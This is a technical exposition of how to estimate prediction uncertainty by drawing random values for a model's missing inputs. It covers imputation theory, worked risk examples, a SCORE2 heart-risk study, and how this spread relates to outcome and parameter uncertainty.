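# Estimating predictive uncertainty by Monte Carlo sampling of missing inputs, and the limits of the standard deviation

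## Prediction when some inputs are missing

Monte Carlo sampling of missing inputs estimates how uncertain a model's prediction is when some of its inputs are missing. A computer fills the gaps with random plausible values, runs the model, repeats this many times and reports the spread of the results, usually as a standard deviation. The method descends from multiple imputation, which the statistician Donald Rubin developed in the 1970s for incomplete survey data.

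Most predictive models need a complete set of inputs, but everyday records are seldom complete. *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* (Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 6,600 patients who had lung surgery in Manchester or Liverpool. Diffusion capacity, a measure of how well the lungs pass gas into the blood, was missing for 1,208 of them, and creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, for 606. The dataset did not include any variable that was missing for more than 20% of patients. Solar power forecasting models use a site's recent output as input, and *Predictive Uncertainty in Short-Term PV Forecasting under Missing Data* (Pashmchi, Benoit and Kanagawa, 2026) cites gaps in such records that last for weeks or months.

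Someone is usually waiting to act on the prediction. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* describes a hospital system that calculated each patient's risk of nausea and vomiting after surgery while the patient was already under anaesthetic. The doctor could no longer ask for missing information and had to act on the available inputs. A family doctor with a patient in the room can also order the missing test and decide when the result comes back, though this takes time and money. Both doctors would want to know how much the prediction might change if the missing inputs were known, and the family doctor would also want to know which one to obtain first.

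### Terms

The *predictor* is a fixed, trained function f that turns a complete set of inputs into a prediction, such as a risk or a class probability. The *observed inputs*, x_O, are those known for the case at hand, and the *missing inputs*, x_M, are the rest. Josse, Prost and Varoquaux (2019), in *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values*, give an example with five inputs, (1.1, 2.3, −3.1, 8, 5.27), of which the second and fifth are missing. Here x_O holds 1.1, −3.1 and 8, and x_M holds 2.3 and 5.27, which the person using the model does not see.

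The *outcome* is what actually happens, in this case whether the patient has a heart attack. It is distinct from the prediction even when every input is known. A predictor may give a risk of 10% for a complete record, with no uncertainty about that figure, and the patient may still either have a heart attack or not.

A *distribution* gives the possible values of a missing input and their probabilities. The relevant one for filling in missing inputs is the *conditional distribution*, p(x_M | x_O), which gives the probabilities of the missing values x_M among cases with the same observed values x_O. For example, blood pressure varies less among people in their twenties with no heart disease than in the whole population, and its average is lower.

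The *mean* of a distribution is the average of its values, each weighted by its probability. The *variance* is the average squared distance from the mean, weighted in the same way. The *standard deviation* is the square root of the variance, so it has the same units as the values. For example, if a risk is equally likely to be 2% or 6%, the mean is 4%. Both values are 2 percentage points from the mean, so the variance is 4 and the standard deviation is 2 percentage points.

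A *threshold decision* is a decision to act if and only if the prediction reaches a set level, such as starting treatment when the predicted risk is 8% or more. An error changes the decision only if it moves the prediction across the threshold, so a large error may have no effect, while a small error near the threshold can reverse the decision.

### Why an input is missing

How to fill in a missing input depends on why it is missing. In 1976 Rubin classified the reasons into three mechanisms. The literature still uses his names for them, although two of the names sound almost alike and mean quite different things.

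Data are *missing completely at random* when the chance that a value is missing does not depend on any of the values, recorded or unrecorded. Austin, White and colleagues (2021), in *Missing Data in Clinical Research*, give the example of a blood sample that the laboratory loses or damages. The patients with missing results are then a random subset of all patients, so the other patients' results are representative of theirs.

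*Missing at random* is a weaker condition. The chance that a value is missing may depend on the recorded values, but among people with the same recorded values it does not depend on the missing value itself. *What is the difference between missing completely at random* (Bhaskaran and Smeeth, 2014) uses the example of blood pressure in routine health records. Doctors seldom measure it in young, healthy people, who tend to have low readings, so the missing readings are lower on the whole than the recorded ones. In the paper's simulation of 100,000 people, the reading was missing with probability 0.8 for young people without cardiovascular disease and 0.1 for elderly people with it. The missing and recorded readings had clearly different distributions overall, but similar ones among people of the same age and disease status. The recorded readings of similar patients therefore supply plausible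 values for a missing reading when the patient's age and disease status are known.

Data are *missing not at random* when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, even among people whose other recorded data are the same. In Bhaskaran and Smeeth's example, a doctor is more likely to weigh a patient who is visibly overweight and record their body mass index. The missing values are then lower than those recorded for otherwise similar patients, so filling the gaps from the recorded values gives numbers that are too high.

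It is impossible to tell from a dataset alone whether its values are missing at random or not at random, because checking would require the missing values. Austin and colleagues leave the decision to clinical judgement. The reason values are missing can also change once a model is in daily use. If values were missing from a research study because a machine occasionally failed, the study is a poor guide to a clinic where doctors skip the test for patients who look well.

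Josse and colleagues also construct a case in which knowing that an input is missing helps predict the outcome. An input x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and is missing half the time, by chance. The outcome averages x when the input is recorded and 3x when it is missing. A predictor based on x alone gives 2x, the average over all cases. Since x averages 1/2, filling in the missing values with random draws gives an average prediction of 1, but the correct prediction when x is missing is 3/2. More draws do not correct this error, so the modeller has to add an input that indicates whether x is missing.

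### Filling a gap once and filling it many times

*Single imputation* replaces each missing value with one plausible value. According to Tsvetanova and colleagues, QRISK, a model that estimates the future risk of cardiovascular disease, in practice replaces a missing number with the mean and a missing category with the most common one. A more careful version uses the observed inputs, so that a missing blood pressure becomes the average for people of the same age and sex. Both versions need little computation, but their output doesn't indicate that any inputs were missing.

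That prediction can be wrong on average, as well as overconfident. Josse and colleagues show this with an input that is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and an outcome that is on average the square of the input. Filling in a missing input with the mean, 1/2, gives a prediction of 1/4, but the average of the squares over all possible inputs is 1/3. The prediction for the average input differs from the average of the predictions because the predictor is curved. A straight-line predictor would not have this problem, but the logistic models common in medicine are curved on the scale of risk.

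*Multiple imputation* replaces the single guess with many random draws. Each draw produces a *completion*, a full set of inputs from which the predictor makes a prediction. Josse and colleagues proved that the average of these predictions is the best possible prediction for an incomplete case under squared error if the predictor is optimal for complete inputs, the draws come from the true conditional distribution, and the inputs are missing at random. In the example with the square, the average is 1/3.

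The draws also show how much the predictions vary, which a single guess can't show. The missing inputs hardly matter for a patient whose risk is near 5% under every completion, but they matter a great deal if the risk ranges from 1% to 15%. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, a study of patients in hospital with COVID-19, proposes giving the doctor this range of probabilities along with their average.

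Pashmchi and colleagues measured what happens when a forecaster ignores these differences. They took about a year of hourly solar output from industrial sites in Čačak, Serbia, deleted whole weeks at a time until 29.5% of the values were missing, and forecast the output one hour ahead. After single imputation, the intervals meant to contain the true output 95% of the time were too narrow. Multiple imputation made them wider and better calibrated, and the forecasts were about as accurate. But the researchers deleted weeks from the training data as well as from the forecasting inputs, and they retrained their model for every imputation, so inputs missing at forecast time account for only part of the widening.

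*LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (Van Buuren, 2026) tests GPT-4o mini against a principle from the theory of multiple imputation, that uncertainty should grow as information is removed. The model answered each question ten times as the passage containing the answer was cut back. On questions that depended heavily on the passage, accuracy fell to 0.05 once the passage was gone, but the most frequent answer still made up 52% of the samples on average. The entropy of the answers, which measures their variety, followed the loss of accuracy much better than this percentage did. Even so, for 41 of 400 questions, the model without the passage consistently gave the same wrong answer, so repeated sampling showed almost no uncertainty.

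There is a good case for single imputation when only the prediction matters. Josse and colleagues proved that even filling every gap with the same constant is enough if the training data are filled the same way, the learning method is flexible, the data are plentiful and the values are missing at random. Tsvetanova and colleagues consider multiple imputation hard to use in practice because the clinic may lack the original data, the imputation models or the computing power. For models that have to accept gaps, they recommend either regression-based single imputation or a separate model for each pattern of missing inputs. Their lung surgery model has 12 inputs, so the second option would require up to 4,096 models. Neither option provides a measure of how much the prediction might change once the missing values are known, and both depend on someone being free to redevelop the predictor.

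The economist Charles Manski objects to imputing missing values, which he calls "making stuff up". In *Inference with Imputed Data* (2022), he argues that what can be learned from incomplete data depends on which assumptions are credible in the particular setting, and that no general recipe can replace them. He is writing about estimates for whole populations, but the objection applies equally to predictions for a single patient. Random draws from a badly chosen distribution produce an uncertainty estimate that looks precise but has no bearing on the real uncertainty.

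### Where multiple imputation came from

Before Rubin's work, statisticians compared ways of filling in missing values with a best estimate, mostly assuming, without saying so, that data were missing completely at random. In *A Conversation with Donald B. Rubin* (Li and Mealli, 2014), Rubin called this earlier state of the field "extremely ad hoc".

Multiple imputation arose from the problem of missing income figures in the Current Population Survey, a large American household survey. The US Census Bureau was filling the gaps by hot deck imputation, which copies the value of a similar respondent. In 1977 Fritz Scheuren, who was working on a joint project of the bureau and the Social Security Administration, saw that this made it impossible to calculate the variance properly, and asked Rubin what to do instead. Rubin suggested making several complete versions of the dataset, perhaps five,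 with different random draws in the gaps. According to *2.1 Historic overview*, a section of Stef van Buuren's online textbook, his proposal had no formulas for combining the results and emphasized studying how they varied because of the uncertainty in the imputed values. The formulas followed in Rubin's 1987 book. Now that computing is cheap, Austin and colleagues describe 20 to 100 versions as common.

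Rubin wanted to estimate facts about a population from an incomplete table, and his method repeats the entire analysis on each filled-in version of the table. In prediction for a new case, the predictor already exists and stays the same, the gaps are in one person's record, and the outcome has not happened yet. Hoogland, Barreveld and colleagues point out in *Handling missing predictor values when validating and applying a prediction model* that the standard methods for developing a model do not carry over directly to a single new patient. But Rubin's original proposal, to draw the missing values many times and look at how the results vary, still applies.

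### An example with two unknown inputs

In an invented example, a predictor starts from a risk of 1%, adds 6 percentage points if condition A is present, and adds 8 points if condition B is present. A patient has not been tested for either condition. Among patients with the same observed inputs, A is present with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.1, and the two are independent. Patients are treated if their risk is 8% or higher.

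Two missing inputs, each either present or absent, have four possible completions. Under independence, the probability of each completion is the product of the two inputs' separate probabilities.

| A | B | Probability | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 1% |
| present | absent | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 1% + 6% = 7% |
| absent | present | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 1% + 8% = 9% |
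| present | present | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 1% + 6% + 8% = 15% |

The mean of the four predictions, each weighted by its probability, is 0.45 × 1% + 0.45 × 7% + 0.05 × 9% + 0.05 × 15% = 4.8%.

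## From random completions to a spread of predictions

The mean of 4.8% in the example with conditions A and B is not a risk that the patient can actually have. Once the test results arrive, the predictor will give 1%, 7%, 9% or 15%. These four values and their probabilities make up the *distribution of predictions*. Its standard deviation is the *spread*. The variance is

0.45 × (1 − 4.8)² + 0.45 × (7 − 4.8)² + 0.05 × (9 − 4.8)² + 0.05 × (15 − 4.8)² = 14.76,

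and its square root is 3.84 percentage points. The 15% prediction accounts for more than a third of the variance, although its probability is only 5%, because it is so far from the mean.

This calculation is exact, but it requires a list of every completion. Twenty missing yes-or-no inputs have more than a million completions, and an input such as blood pressure can take any value in a range. The Monte Carlo method uses a random sample of completions instead of the full list.

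### The procedure

1. Draw values for all the missing inputs from their conditional distribution, p(x_M | x_O).
2. Add the observed inputs to make a completion and run the predictor on it. Draw number i gives the prediction f_i = f(x_O, x_M,i).
3. Repeat the first two steps until there are n predictions.
4. Calculate their mean, m = (f_1 + f_2 + … + f_n) / n.
5. Calculate their standard deviation, s = √{[(f_1 − m)² + (f_2 − m)² + … + (f_n − m)²] / (n − 1)}.
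6. Report m and s, and keep the whole list of predictions.

The divisor is n − 1 because the draws lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true mean, so dividing by n would make the variance too small on average. In the example, five draws might give risks of 1%, 7%, 1%, 7% and 9%. Their mean is 5%, the squared distances from it add up to 56, and s is √(56/4), or about 3.74 percentage points.

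The steps are the same as those in *Supplement 1 to the GUM* (2008), a guide from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) for laboratories that have to state the uncertainty of a measurement. The GUM is the committee's general guide to measurement uncertainty. In the supplement, the uncertain inputs are quantities the laboratory knows only approximately, such as a voltage or a temperature, but the arithmetic does not depend on why an input is uncertain.

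The full list of predictions is worth keeping because it cannot be recovered from the mean and standard deviation. The share of predictions at or above the 8% treatment threshold estimates the probability that the patient's risk will reach that threshold. In the example, this share is exactly 10%. The modeller can also sort the list and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5% to get an interval that holds the middle 95% of the predictions.

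If the missing inputs are related, they must be drawn jointly in the first step. Suppose that B occurs only in patients who have A, while each condition is as common as before. The risk is then 1% with probability 0.5, 7% with probability 0.4 and 15% with probability 0.1. The mean is still 4.8%, but the spread is 4.42 points instead of 3.84, and the highest risk is twice as likely. Drawing A and B separately would give the correct mean here but understate the spread.

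### How many draws are enough

A second run with new random numbers gives a slightly different spread. If the predictions roughly follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the typical error of s is about 1/√(2(n − 1)) of the true spread, which is 13% at 30 draws and 3% at 500. Halving the error takes about four times as many draws.

| Draws | Typical error of the spread | Chance that no draw gives 15% |
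|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35% | 77% |
| 20 | 16% | 36% |
| 30 | 13% | 21% |
| 100 | 7% | 0.6% |
| 500 | 3% | practically zero |

The last column is for the A and B example. Each draw has a 5% chance of giving a risk of 15%, so the probability that none of the 20 draws does is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. There is a 12% chance that none of the draws includes condition B. The list then contains only risks of 1% and 7%, so the estimated spread cannot be more than 3.1 points, and the doctor could not tell from the list that a higher risk is possible.

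The number of missing inputs does not appear in the formula, so ten missing inputs need no more draws than two if the resulting predictions have a distribution of the same shape. The example's distribution is far from bell-shaped, and the formula suits it only because its extreme predictions happen to have about as much weight as those of a normal distribution. But if the only missing input is a condition present in 1% of similar patients, the typical error of the spread is more than 20% even with 500 draws, and about one run in 150 contains no case of the condition and gives a spread of zero.

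Some medical applications have used very few draws. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* used five completions of each COVID-19 patient's record and proposed showing doctors the range of the predictions. Five draws may be enough for an average, but the range they give is unreliable. In the A and B example, all five draws would give the same risk about 4% of the time. The range also tends to widen with more draws, so ranges from different numbers of draws are not comparable.

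JCGM suggests a million draws for a 95% interval that is correct to one or two significant digits. If the model is so slow that only 50 or 100 draws are practical, JCGM suggests assuming a normal distribution and using the mean and standard deviation. It also describes a procedure that sets the number of draws during the calculation. The computer makes separate runs of at least 10,000 draws, compares their results, and stops when twice the standard error of each result is no more than half a unit in the last digit that the laboratory wants to report. By this standard, reporting the spread in the example as 3.8 points takes about 12,000 draws, but reporting it as 4 points takes only about 120. A risk calculator runs in a tiny fraction of a second, so there is seldom a good reason to stop at 20 draws.

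### The spread and the standard error of the mean

The estimated spread settles at a fixed value as the number of draws grows, here 3.84 points. The *standard error of the mean* instead measures how far the average of the draws is likely to be from the true mean of the distribution. It equals the spread divided by √n, where n is the number of draws, so it falls towards zero as n grows. It is 0.70 points at 30 draws, 0.17 at 500 and 0.004 at a million.

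The two are easy to confuse, since both are standard deviations and software often prints both. According to Eurachem's *Using repeated measurements to improve the standard uncertainty*, a leaflet from a European network of analytical laboratories, analysts are often unsure when to divide by the square root of the number of observations. Dividing is right when a chemist measures the same sample several times and averages the results, because each measurement adds information about the sample and the random errors partly cancel. Random completions add no information about the patient and only show more precisely what the observed inputs already imply.

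None of the four possible risks is within 2 points of 4.8%, so a doctor who read "4.8%, plus or minus 0.17" after 500 draws would wrongly think that the risk was almost settled. The standard error is useful for deciding whether to make more draws, but the spread describes the uncertainty in the patient's risk.

### Prediction with a generative network

*Generative Imputation and Stochastic Prediction* (Kachuee, Karkkainen and colleagues, 2019) used a neural network to produce random completions. This network, the *generator*, receives the observed inputs, a record of which inputs are missing and some random noise, and fills the gaps. A second network, the *discriminator*, is trained to distinguish the filled values from the observed ones. The researchers trained the two against each other, so the generator improved as the discriminator detected its mistakes. Different noise gives a different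 completion of the same case.

They then trained a predictor on these completions, randomly filling in each case again on every pass through the data. To classify a new case, they made 128 completions, ran the predictor on each and averaged the class probabilities. Accuracy on a set of satellite data hardly improved beyond 64 completions. On small photographs with rectangular regions missing, using 128 completions instead of one raised accuracy from 83.6% to 84.0% when a fifth of the image was missing, and from 29.4% to 32.1% when nine tenths was missing. These results concern the average prediction, so they are little guide to how many draws are needed to estimate the spread.

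An artificial test shows what can go wrong with a learned generator. The researchers placed four clusters of points at the corners of a square and gave diagonally opposite corners the same class. If only a point's vertical position is known, both classes are equally likely. Their own generator produced points from both possible clusters, though not in exactly the right proportions. A rival generator produced points from only one, so the predictor was confident in one class when both were equally likely. Drawing more samples from that generator would not have corrected the error.

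### A test on a heart-risk calculator

SCORE2 is a European calculator that estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. It needs age, smoking status, diabetes status, systolic blood pressure, total cholesterol and HDL cholesterol. People know the first three, but the others require a measurement. In *Comparing imputation approaches to handle systematically missing inputs in risk calculators*, Mühlemann, Stange and colleagues (2025) tested how well the calculator works without these measurements. They had complete records of 359 women aged 40 to 69 from a hospital in Bern. For each woman in turn, they treated her blood pressure and cholesterol values as unknown, built the imputation model from the other 358 records, and compared the resulting risk estimate with her *full-input risk*, the SCORE2 risk calculated from her complete record.

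They compared five methods. Mean filling uses the average blood pressure and cholesterol of all the women. The conditional mean uses the averages expected for the woman's age and body mass index (BMI). Two methods use random completions and keep the whole distribution of predictions. One draws from MICE, a common imputation program that fills one input at a time from the others, and the other draws from a copula, a model of how the inputs vary together. The fifth method, averaged MICE, also draws from MICE but keeps only the mean of the predicted risks, which Mühlemann and colleagues say "defeats one of the main purposes of multiple imputation".

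One of the study's invented patients is a 60-year-old smoker without diabetes whose BMI is 23. Her full-input risk is 11.2%. Mean filling gives 8.2%, averaged MICE 7.7% and the conditional mean 8.5%. All three are too low, mainly because her blood pressure is 150 mmHg, while the average is 124 for the whole group and 126 for women of her age and BMI. No method could have inferred her blood pressure from the observed inputs. With 500 draws, both distributions reach 11.2%, but only in their upper tails. In the copula distribution, 95% of the predictions are above 5%, the study's threshold for high risk.

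Using more information does not guarantee a better guess for an individual. Another invented patient is 65, does not smoke and has a BMI of 37. Women like her tend to have high blood pressure, so filling in the conditional mean gives her 138 mmHg and a risk of 5.3%. Her actual blood pressure is 110 and her full-input risk is 4.3%. Mean filling, which ignores her weight, gives 4.0% and correctly puts her below the 5% line. For a third patient, with a full-input risk of 0.9%, the distributions are much narrower, partly because a risk near zero cannot fall far and changes by fewer percentage points than a high risk for the same change in blood pressure.

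To compare a distribution with the single number that turns out to be right, the researchers used the *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS. Let F(x) be the share of predictions that are at most x, and y the full-input risk. The score is

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx,

where 1{x ≥ y} is 0 below y and 1 from y upwards. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecast scores zero. In the A and B example, suppose the tests find A but not B, so that the risk is 7%. F is 0.45 between 1% and 7%, 0.90 between 7% and 9%, and 0.95 between 9% and 15%. The score is 6 × 0.45² + 2 × 0.10² + 6 × 0.05² = 1.25 points. A single number scores its distance from the truth, so the mean of 4.8% scores 2.2. (Mühlemann and colleagues describe the CRPS as a generalization of the mean squared error, but by this formula it generalizes the absolute error.)

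The *Brier score* applies to events that either happen or do not. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. If 95% of a woman's predictions are above 5% and her full-input risk is also above 5%, her score is (0.95 − 1)², or 0.0025. A method that gives each woman a single predicted risk in effect states a probability of 0 or 1 that her full-input risk is above 5%, so its average Brier score is the share of women it puts on the wrong side of 5%.

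| Method | CRPS, total cholesterol missing | CRPS, all three missing | Brier score for risk above 5%, all three missing | Brier score for risk below 1%, all three missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean filling | 0.145 | 0.547 | 0.045 | 0.153 |
| Averaged MICE | 0.153 | 0.526 | 0.039 | 0.128 |
| Conditional mean | 0.142 | 0.483 | 0.047 | 0.134 |
| Copula distribution | 0.100 | 0.352 | 0.033 | 0.090 |
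| MICE distribution | 0.101 | 0.346 | 0.031 | 0.089 |

The methods that kept the distribution did better on every measure. The CRPS of the MICE distribution was 34% lower than that of averaged MICE when all three inputs were missing, and the CRPS of the copula distribution was 27% lower than that of the conditional mean. For a normal distribution that matches the real uncertainty, keeping the whole distribution instead of its central value lowers the expected CRPS by 29%, so the distributions need not have been centred any closer to the truth. The gains in the study are about that size, which suggests that the widths were roughly right.

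Because only 26 of the 359 women had a full-input risk above 5%, giving every woman the same probability, 26/359, would produce a Brier score of 0.067. Mean filling improves on this baseline with a score of 0.045, and the MICE distribution scores 0.031, less than half the baseline.

When only total cholesterol was missing, the conditional mean had a slightly lower CRPS than mean filling, and averaged MICE had a slightly higher one. When all three inputs were missing, both did better than mean filling. Nijman, Groenhof and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern in *Real-time imputation of missing predictor values improved the application of prediction models*. Multiple imputation had lower errors than mean filling, but the improvement was not always substantial for individual predictors, and the method seemed most useful when several were missing.

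BMI is not an input of SCORE2, but it helps predict blood pressure and cholesterol. Without it, the CRPS of the MICE distribution rose from 0.346 to 0.385. Mühlemann and colleagues also repeated the copula analysis on random subsets of the women, and recommend data on at least 200 people. Taking more draws does not remove this requirement, because a million draws from a model fitted to data on 50 women would give a very stable estimate of a spread that might be wrong.

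### Classifying patients from the draws

To find high-risk women, a clinic has to decide from each woman's distribution whether to flag her. Mühlemann and colleagues flagged a woman if the share of her predictions above 5% reached a chosen cut-off. With a cut-off of 10%, for example, they would flag her if at least a tenth of her completions gave a risk above 5%.

| Method | High-risk women missed, of 26 | Other women flagged, of 333 |
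|---|---|---|
| Mean filling | 16 | 0 |
| Conditional mean | 13 | 4 |
| Averaged MICE | 12 | 2 |
| MICE distribution, cut-off 30% | 10 | 9 |
| MICE distribution, cut-off 10% | 4 | 15 |
| MICE distribution, cut-off 5% | 1 | 25 |
| MICE distribution, cut-off 1% | 0 | 56 |

The single-number methods missed about half or more of the high-risk women. They flag a woman only if a central estimate of her risk is above 5%, and many women whose full-input risk was that high had missing values that were unusual for their age and weight. With a cut-off of 5%, the MICE distribution flagged 50 women and found 25 of the 26. The other 309 could have gone without the measurements, with one high-risk woman missed. Mühlemann and colleagues favour a low cut-off because a false alarm leads to little more than a blood sample. A higher cut-off would make more sense if a false alarm led to surgery.

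The table probably overstates the advantage of keeping the draws, because the study did not test a more cautious form of mean filling, such as flagging every woman whose estimated risk is above 3%. Very low cut-offs also need many draws. With 500 draws, a 1% cut-off depends on whether five completions are above the line, and a second run could easily give three or seven.

These results measure how well the methods reproduce the full-input risk. The study did not follow the women to see who developed heart disease. If SCORE2 overestimates risk for women in Bern, the predictions from random completions and the full-input risks will both be too high, and neither the CRPS nor the Brier score would reveal the error. The smoker's distribution predicts the risk that SCORE2 will give once her missing inputs are measured, not whether she will have a heart attack.

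## Which uncertainty the spread captures

The spread covers only the uncertainty that measuring the missing inputs would remove. The remaining uncertainty about the outcome is often much larger.

### The law of total variance

Let Y be the outcome, equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The *law of total variance* divides the variance of Y, given only the observed inputs, into two parts:

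Var(Y | x_O) = E[Var(Y | x_O, x_M)] + Var(E[Y | x_O, x_M]).

E stands for a probability-weighted average. The first term on the right is the variance the outcome would still have if all the inputs were known, averaged over the completions. The second is the variance of the expected outcome across completions. If the predictor is correct, the expected outcome for a completion is its predicted risk, so this term is the variance of the predictions. The spread is the square root of that variance.

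A yes-or-no outcome with probability f has variance f(1 − f). With m for the mean prediction and s for the spread, the law becomes

m(1 − m) = average of f(1 − f) + s².

The average of f(1 − f) is m minus the average of f², and s² is the average of f² minus m², so the two add up to m − m². We can therefore estimate both parts from the same random completions.

| Case | Outcome variance | Average variance with inputs known | Variance of predictions | Spread |
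|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every completion gives 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Half give 0%, half give 100% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Conditions A and B | 0.0457 | 0.0442 | 0.0015 | 0.038 |

When every completion gives 50%, the spread is zero because measuring the missing inputs cannot change the prediction, but the outcome is still as uncertain as a coin toss. When the completions give 0% or 100% with equal chance, measuring the missing inputs would settle the outcome. The mean prediction is 50% in both cases, so a doctor who saw only the mean could not tell which patient to test.

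In the A and B example, the missing inputs account for only about 3% of the outcome variance. Their share looks larger in standard deviations (3.8 percentage points for the missing inputs and 21.4 for the outcome) because standard deviations do not add as variances do. But the tests could raise this patient's risk from 4.8% to 15%, well past the treatment threshold.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) defines uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available prediction. Under squared error this is the variance, and other losses give other measures, such as entropy. The squared error of a predicted probability is its Brier score, so s² is the expected improvement in the Brier score from learning all the missing inputs. In the example, the expected score would improve from 0.0457 to 0.0442.

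This improvement is an average, and a test result can make an individual patient's outcome more uncertain. If the tests find A but not B, the risk rises to 7% and the outcome variance to 0.07 × 0.93, or 0.065. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) proves that at least one value of a missing input would not raise the outcome variance, but other values may.

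They also distinguish yes-or-no outcomes from continuous ones. A missing input can affect how much a continuous outcome varies without affecting its average, as when some of the people who rated the training examples were less reliable than others. The spread would then be zero even though the input affects the uncertainty. This cannot happen with a yes-or-no outcome, because its variance depends only on its probability.

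The law holds for any outcome, but the spread gives the correct second term only if the predictor and the sampler are correct. A predictor that doubled every risk in the example would double the spread to 7.7 points, even though the patients were the same.

### Uncertainty about the predictor

A predictor's parameters, such as the number of points that condition A adds to the risk, are estimated from a limited number of people, and a different sample would have given different estimates. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) shows the output of CRASH, a calculator for patients with brain injuries, for an invented 54-year-old. The estimated risk of death or severe disability within six months is 59%, with a 95% interval from 47.7% to 69.3%. No inputs are missing, so the spread is zero, and the interval reflects only uncertainty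 about the parameters.

Uncertainty about the formula's parameters can also change the best estimate of the risk. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 5%. The fitted formula gives 5.1%, but the average over plausible parameter values is 4.7%, which is too low for him to choose the biopsy.

Suppose that in the A and B example, the training data make it equally likely that A adds 4 or 8 points to the risk. The variance of the predictions over the completions is 9.76 if A adds 4 points and 21.76 if it adds 8, an average of 15.76. The mean prediction also differs between the two cases, 3.8% and 5.8%, which adds a variance of 1. The total is 16.76, compared with 14.76 when A was known to add 6 points, and the standard deviation rises from 3.84 to 4.09 points. Testing the patient for A and B would not remove all of this uncertainty.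 If she has A but not B, her risk could still be either 5% or 9%, which are on opposite sides of the treatment threshold.

| Source of uncertainty | What is unknown in the example | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs | Whether the patient has A or B | Testing the patient |
| Parameters | How many points A adds to the risk | More training data |
| Outcome | Whether a patient with a known risk has the event | A predictor with further informative inputs, or waiting |

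More training data reduces uncertainty about a model's parameters, but not every uncertainty about its predictions. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) trained models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, and applied them to the same 100 patients. When only the training sample varied, the middle 95% of a patient's risk estimates covered an average of 22 percentage points with 400 training patients and 4 points with 10,000. When the type of model, the definitions of the measurements and the hospital that supplied the data also varied, the average range was 39 points even with 10,000 training patients. All these models discriminated well between malignant and benign tumours on average, so the usual tests of accuracy would not have revealed how widely the estimates for the same patient differed.

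### Rubin's rules and prediction for one person

*Rubin's rules*, the formulas for combining the results of multiple imputation, also add two variances, but they usually concern a parameter. A researcher fills the gaps in the training table M times and fits the model to each version. Version k gives an estimate β_k with sampling variance U_k, the square of its standard error. The combined estimate is the average of the β_k, and its variance is

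T = W + (1 + 1/M) × V.

The *within-imputation variance*, W, is the average of the U_k. It would exist even if the table were complete, because the table has a limited number of people. The *between-imputation variance*, V, is the variance of the estimates β_k, calculated with the divisor M − 1. It comes from the missing values.

For example, five imputed tables might give coefficients of 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60, each with a standard error of 0.10. Then W is 0.01, V is 0.00625, and T is 0.01 + 1.2 × 0.00625 = 0.0175. The standard error of the combined estimate is 0.132, whereas a researcher who used only one table would report 0.10. The V/M term is the squared standard error of the mean, so it falls towards zero with more imputations, but V does not.

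T applies the law of total variance to a parameter, so it does not measure the uncertainty of one person's prediction. With a complete training table of ten million people, W would be tiny and V would be zero, but the distribution of predictions for a new patient with no blood pressure reading would be no narrower. Mertens, Banzato and de Wreede (2020), in *Construction and assessment of prediction rules for binary outcome*, set out the calculation that prediction requires, which averages the predicted probability over the missing training values, the uncertain parameters and the new person's own missing inputs.

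They tested two ways to approximate this average. The first fills in the missing values once, fits a model and makes a prediction, then repeats these steps many times and averages the predictions. The second combines the coefficients by Rubin's rules and uses the resulting single model for every prediction. On two medical data sets, the predicted probabilities varied substantially less with the first method. A clinic that has only the published coefficients has to use a single model, so the spread of predictions across its random completions can reflect uncertainty about the patient's missing inputs but not about the coefficients.

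Wood, Royston and White (2015), in *The estimation and use of predictions for the assessment of model performance*, describe averaging the predictions from separate imputations either as risks or as log-odds, the scale on which a logistic model is linear. The choice matters when the predictions are far apart. If a patient's risk is equally likely to be 1% or 15%, averaging the risks gives 8%, but averaging the log-odds and converting back gives about 4%. Only the average of the risks is the probability of the outcome given the observed inputs.

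Imputation for a new patient also has to leave out the outcome. Researchers include it when they fill gaps in training data, because this preserves its relationship with the inputs. But if they test a predictor on past patients and use the known outcomes to fill in missing blood pressures, patients who had heart attacks will tend to receive higher values and therefore higher predicted risks. The predictor will look better than it would in a clinic, where nobody knows the outcome yet. Wood and colleagues recommend imputing again without the outcome to test how a predictor performs when some inputs are missing.

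### Dropout and ensembles

Two popular methods for neural networks also take the standard deviation of many predictions, but they vary the model and keep the inputs fixed. *Monte Carlo dropout* runs the same case through a network many times, switching off random parts of the network each time. An *ensemble* runs the same case through a set of networks, usually trained from different random starting values. *Intrinsic uncertainties and where to find them* (Farina, Phillips and Richmond, 2021) treats both as ways of sampling over possible models. The standard deviation therefore estimates uncertainty about the model.

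Neither method detects filled-in inputs. After mean filling, SCORE2 gave the 60-year-old smoker a risk of 8.2%. Several well-trained networks that had learned the same formula would all give about 8.2%, but their agreement would be no evidence that her risk with full inputs was near that figure.

An average of 50% is as ambiguous for an ensemble as for a set of completions. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) compares an ensemble to a group of doctors. The doctors may all be too uncertain to make a diagnosis, or they may make confident diagnoses that contradict each other, and only the second case produces a large standard deviation.

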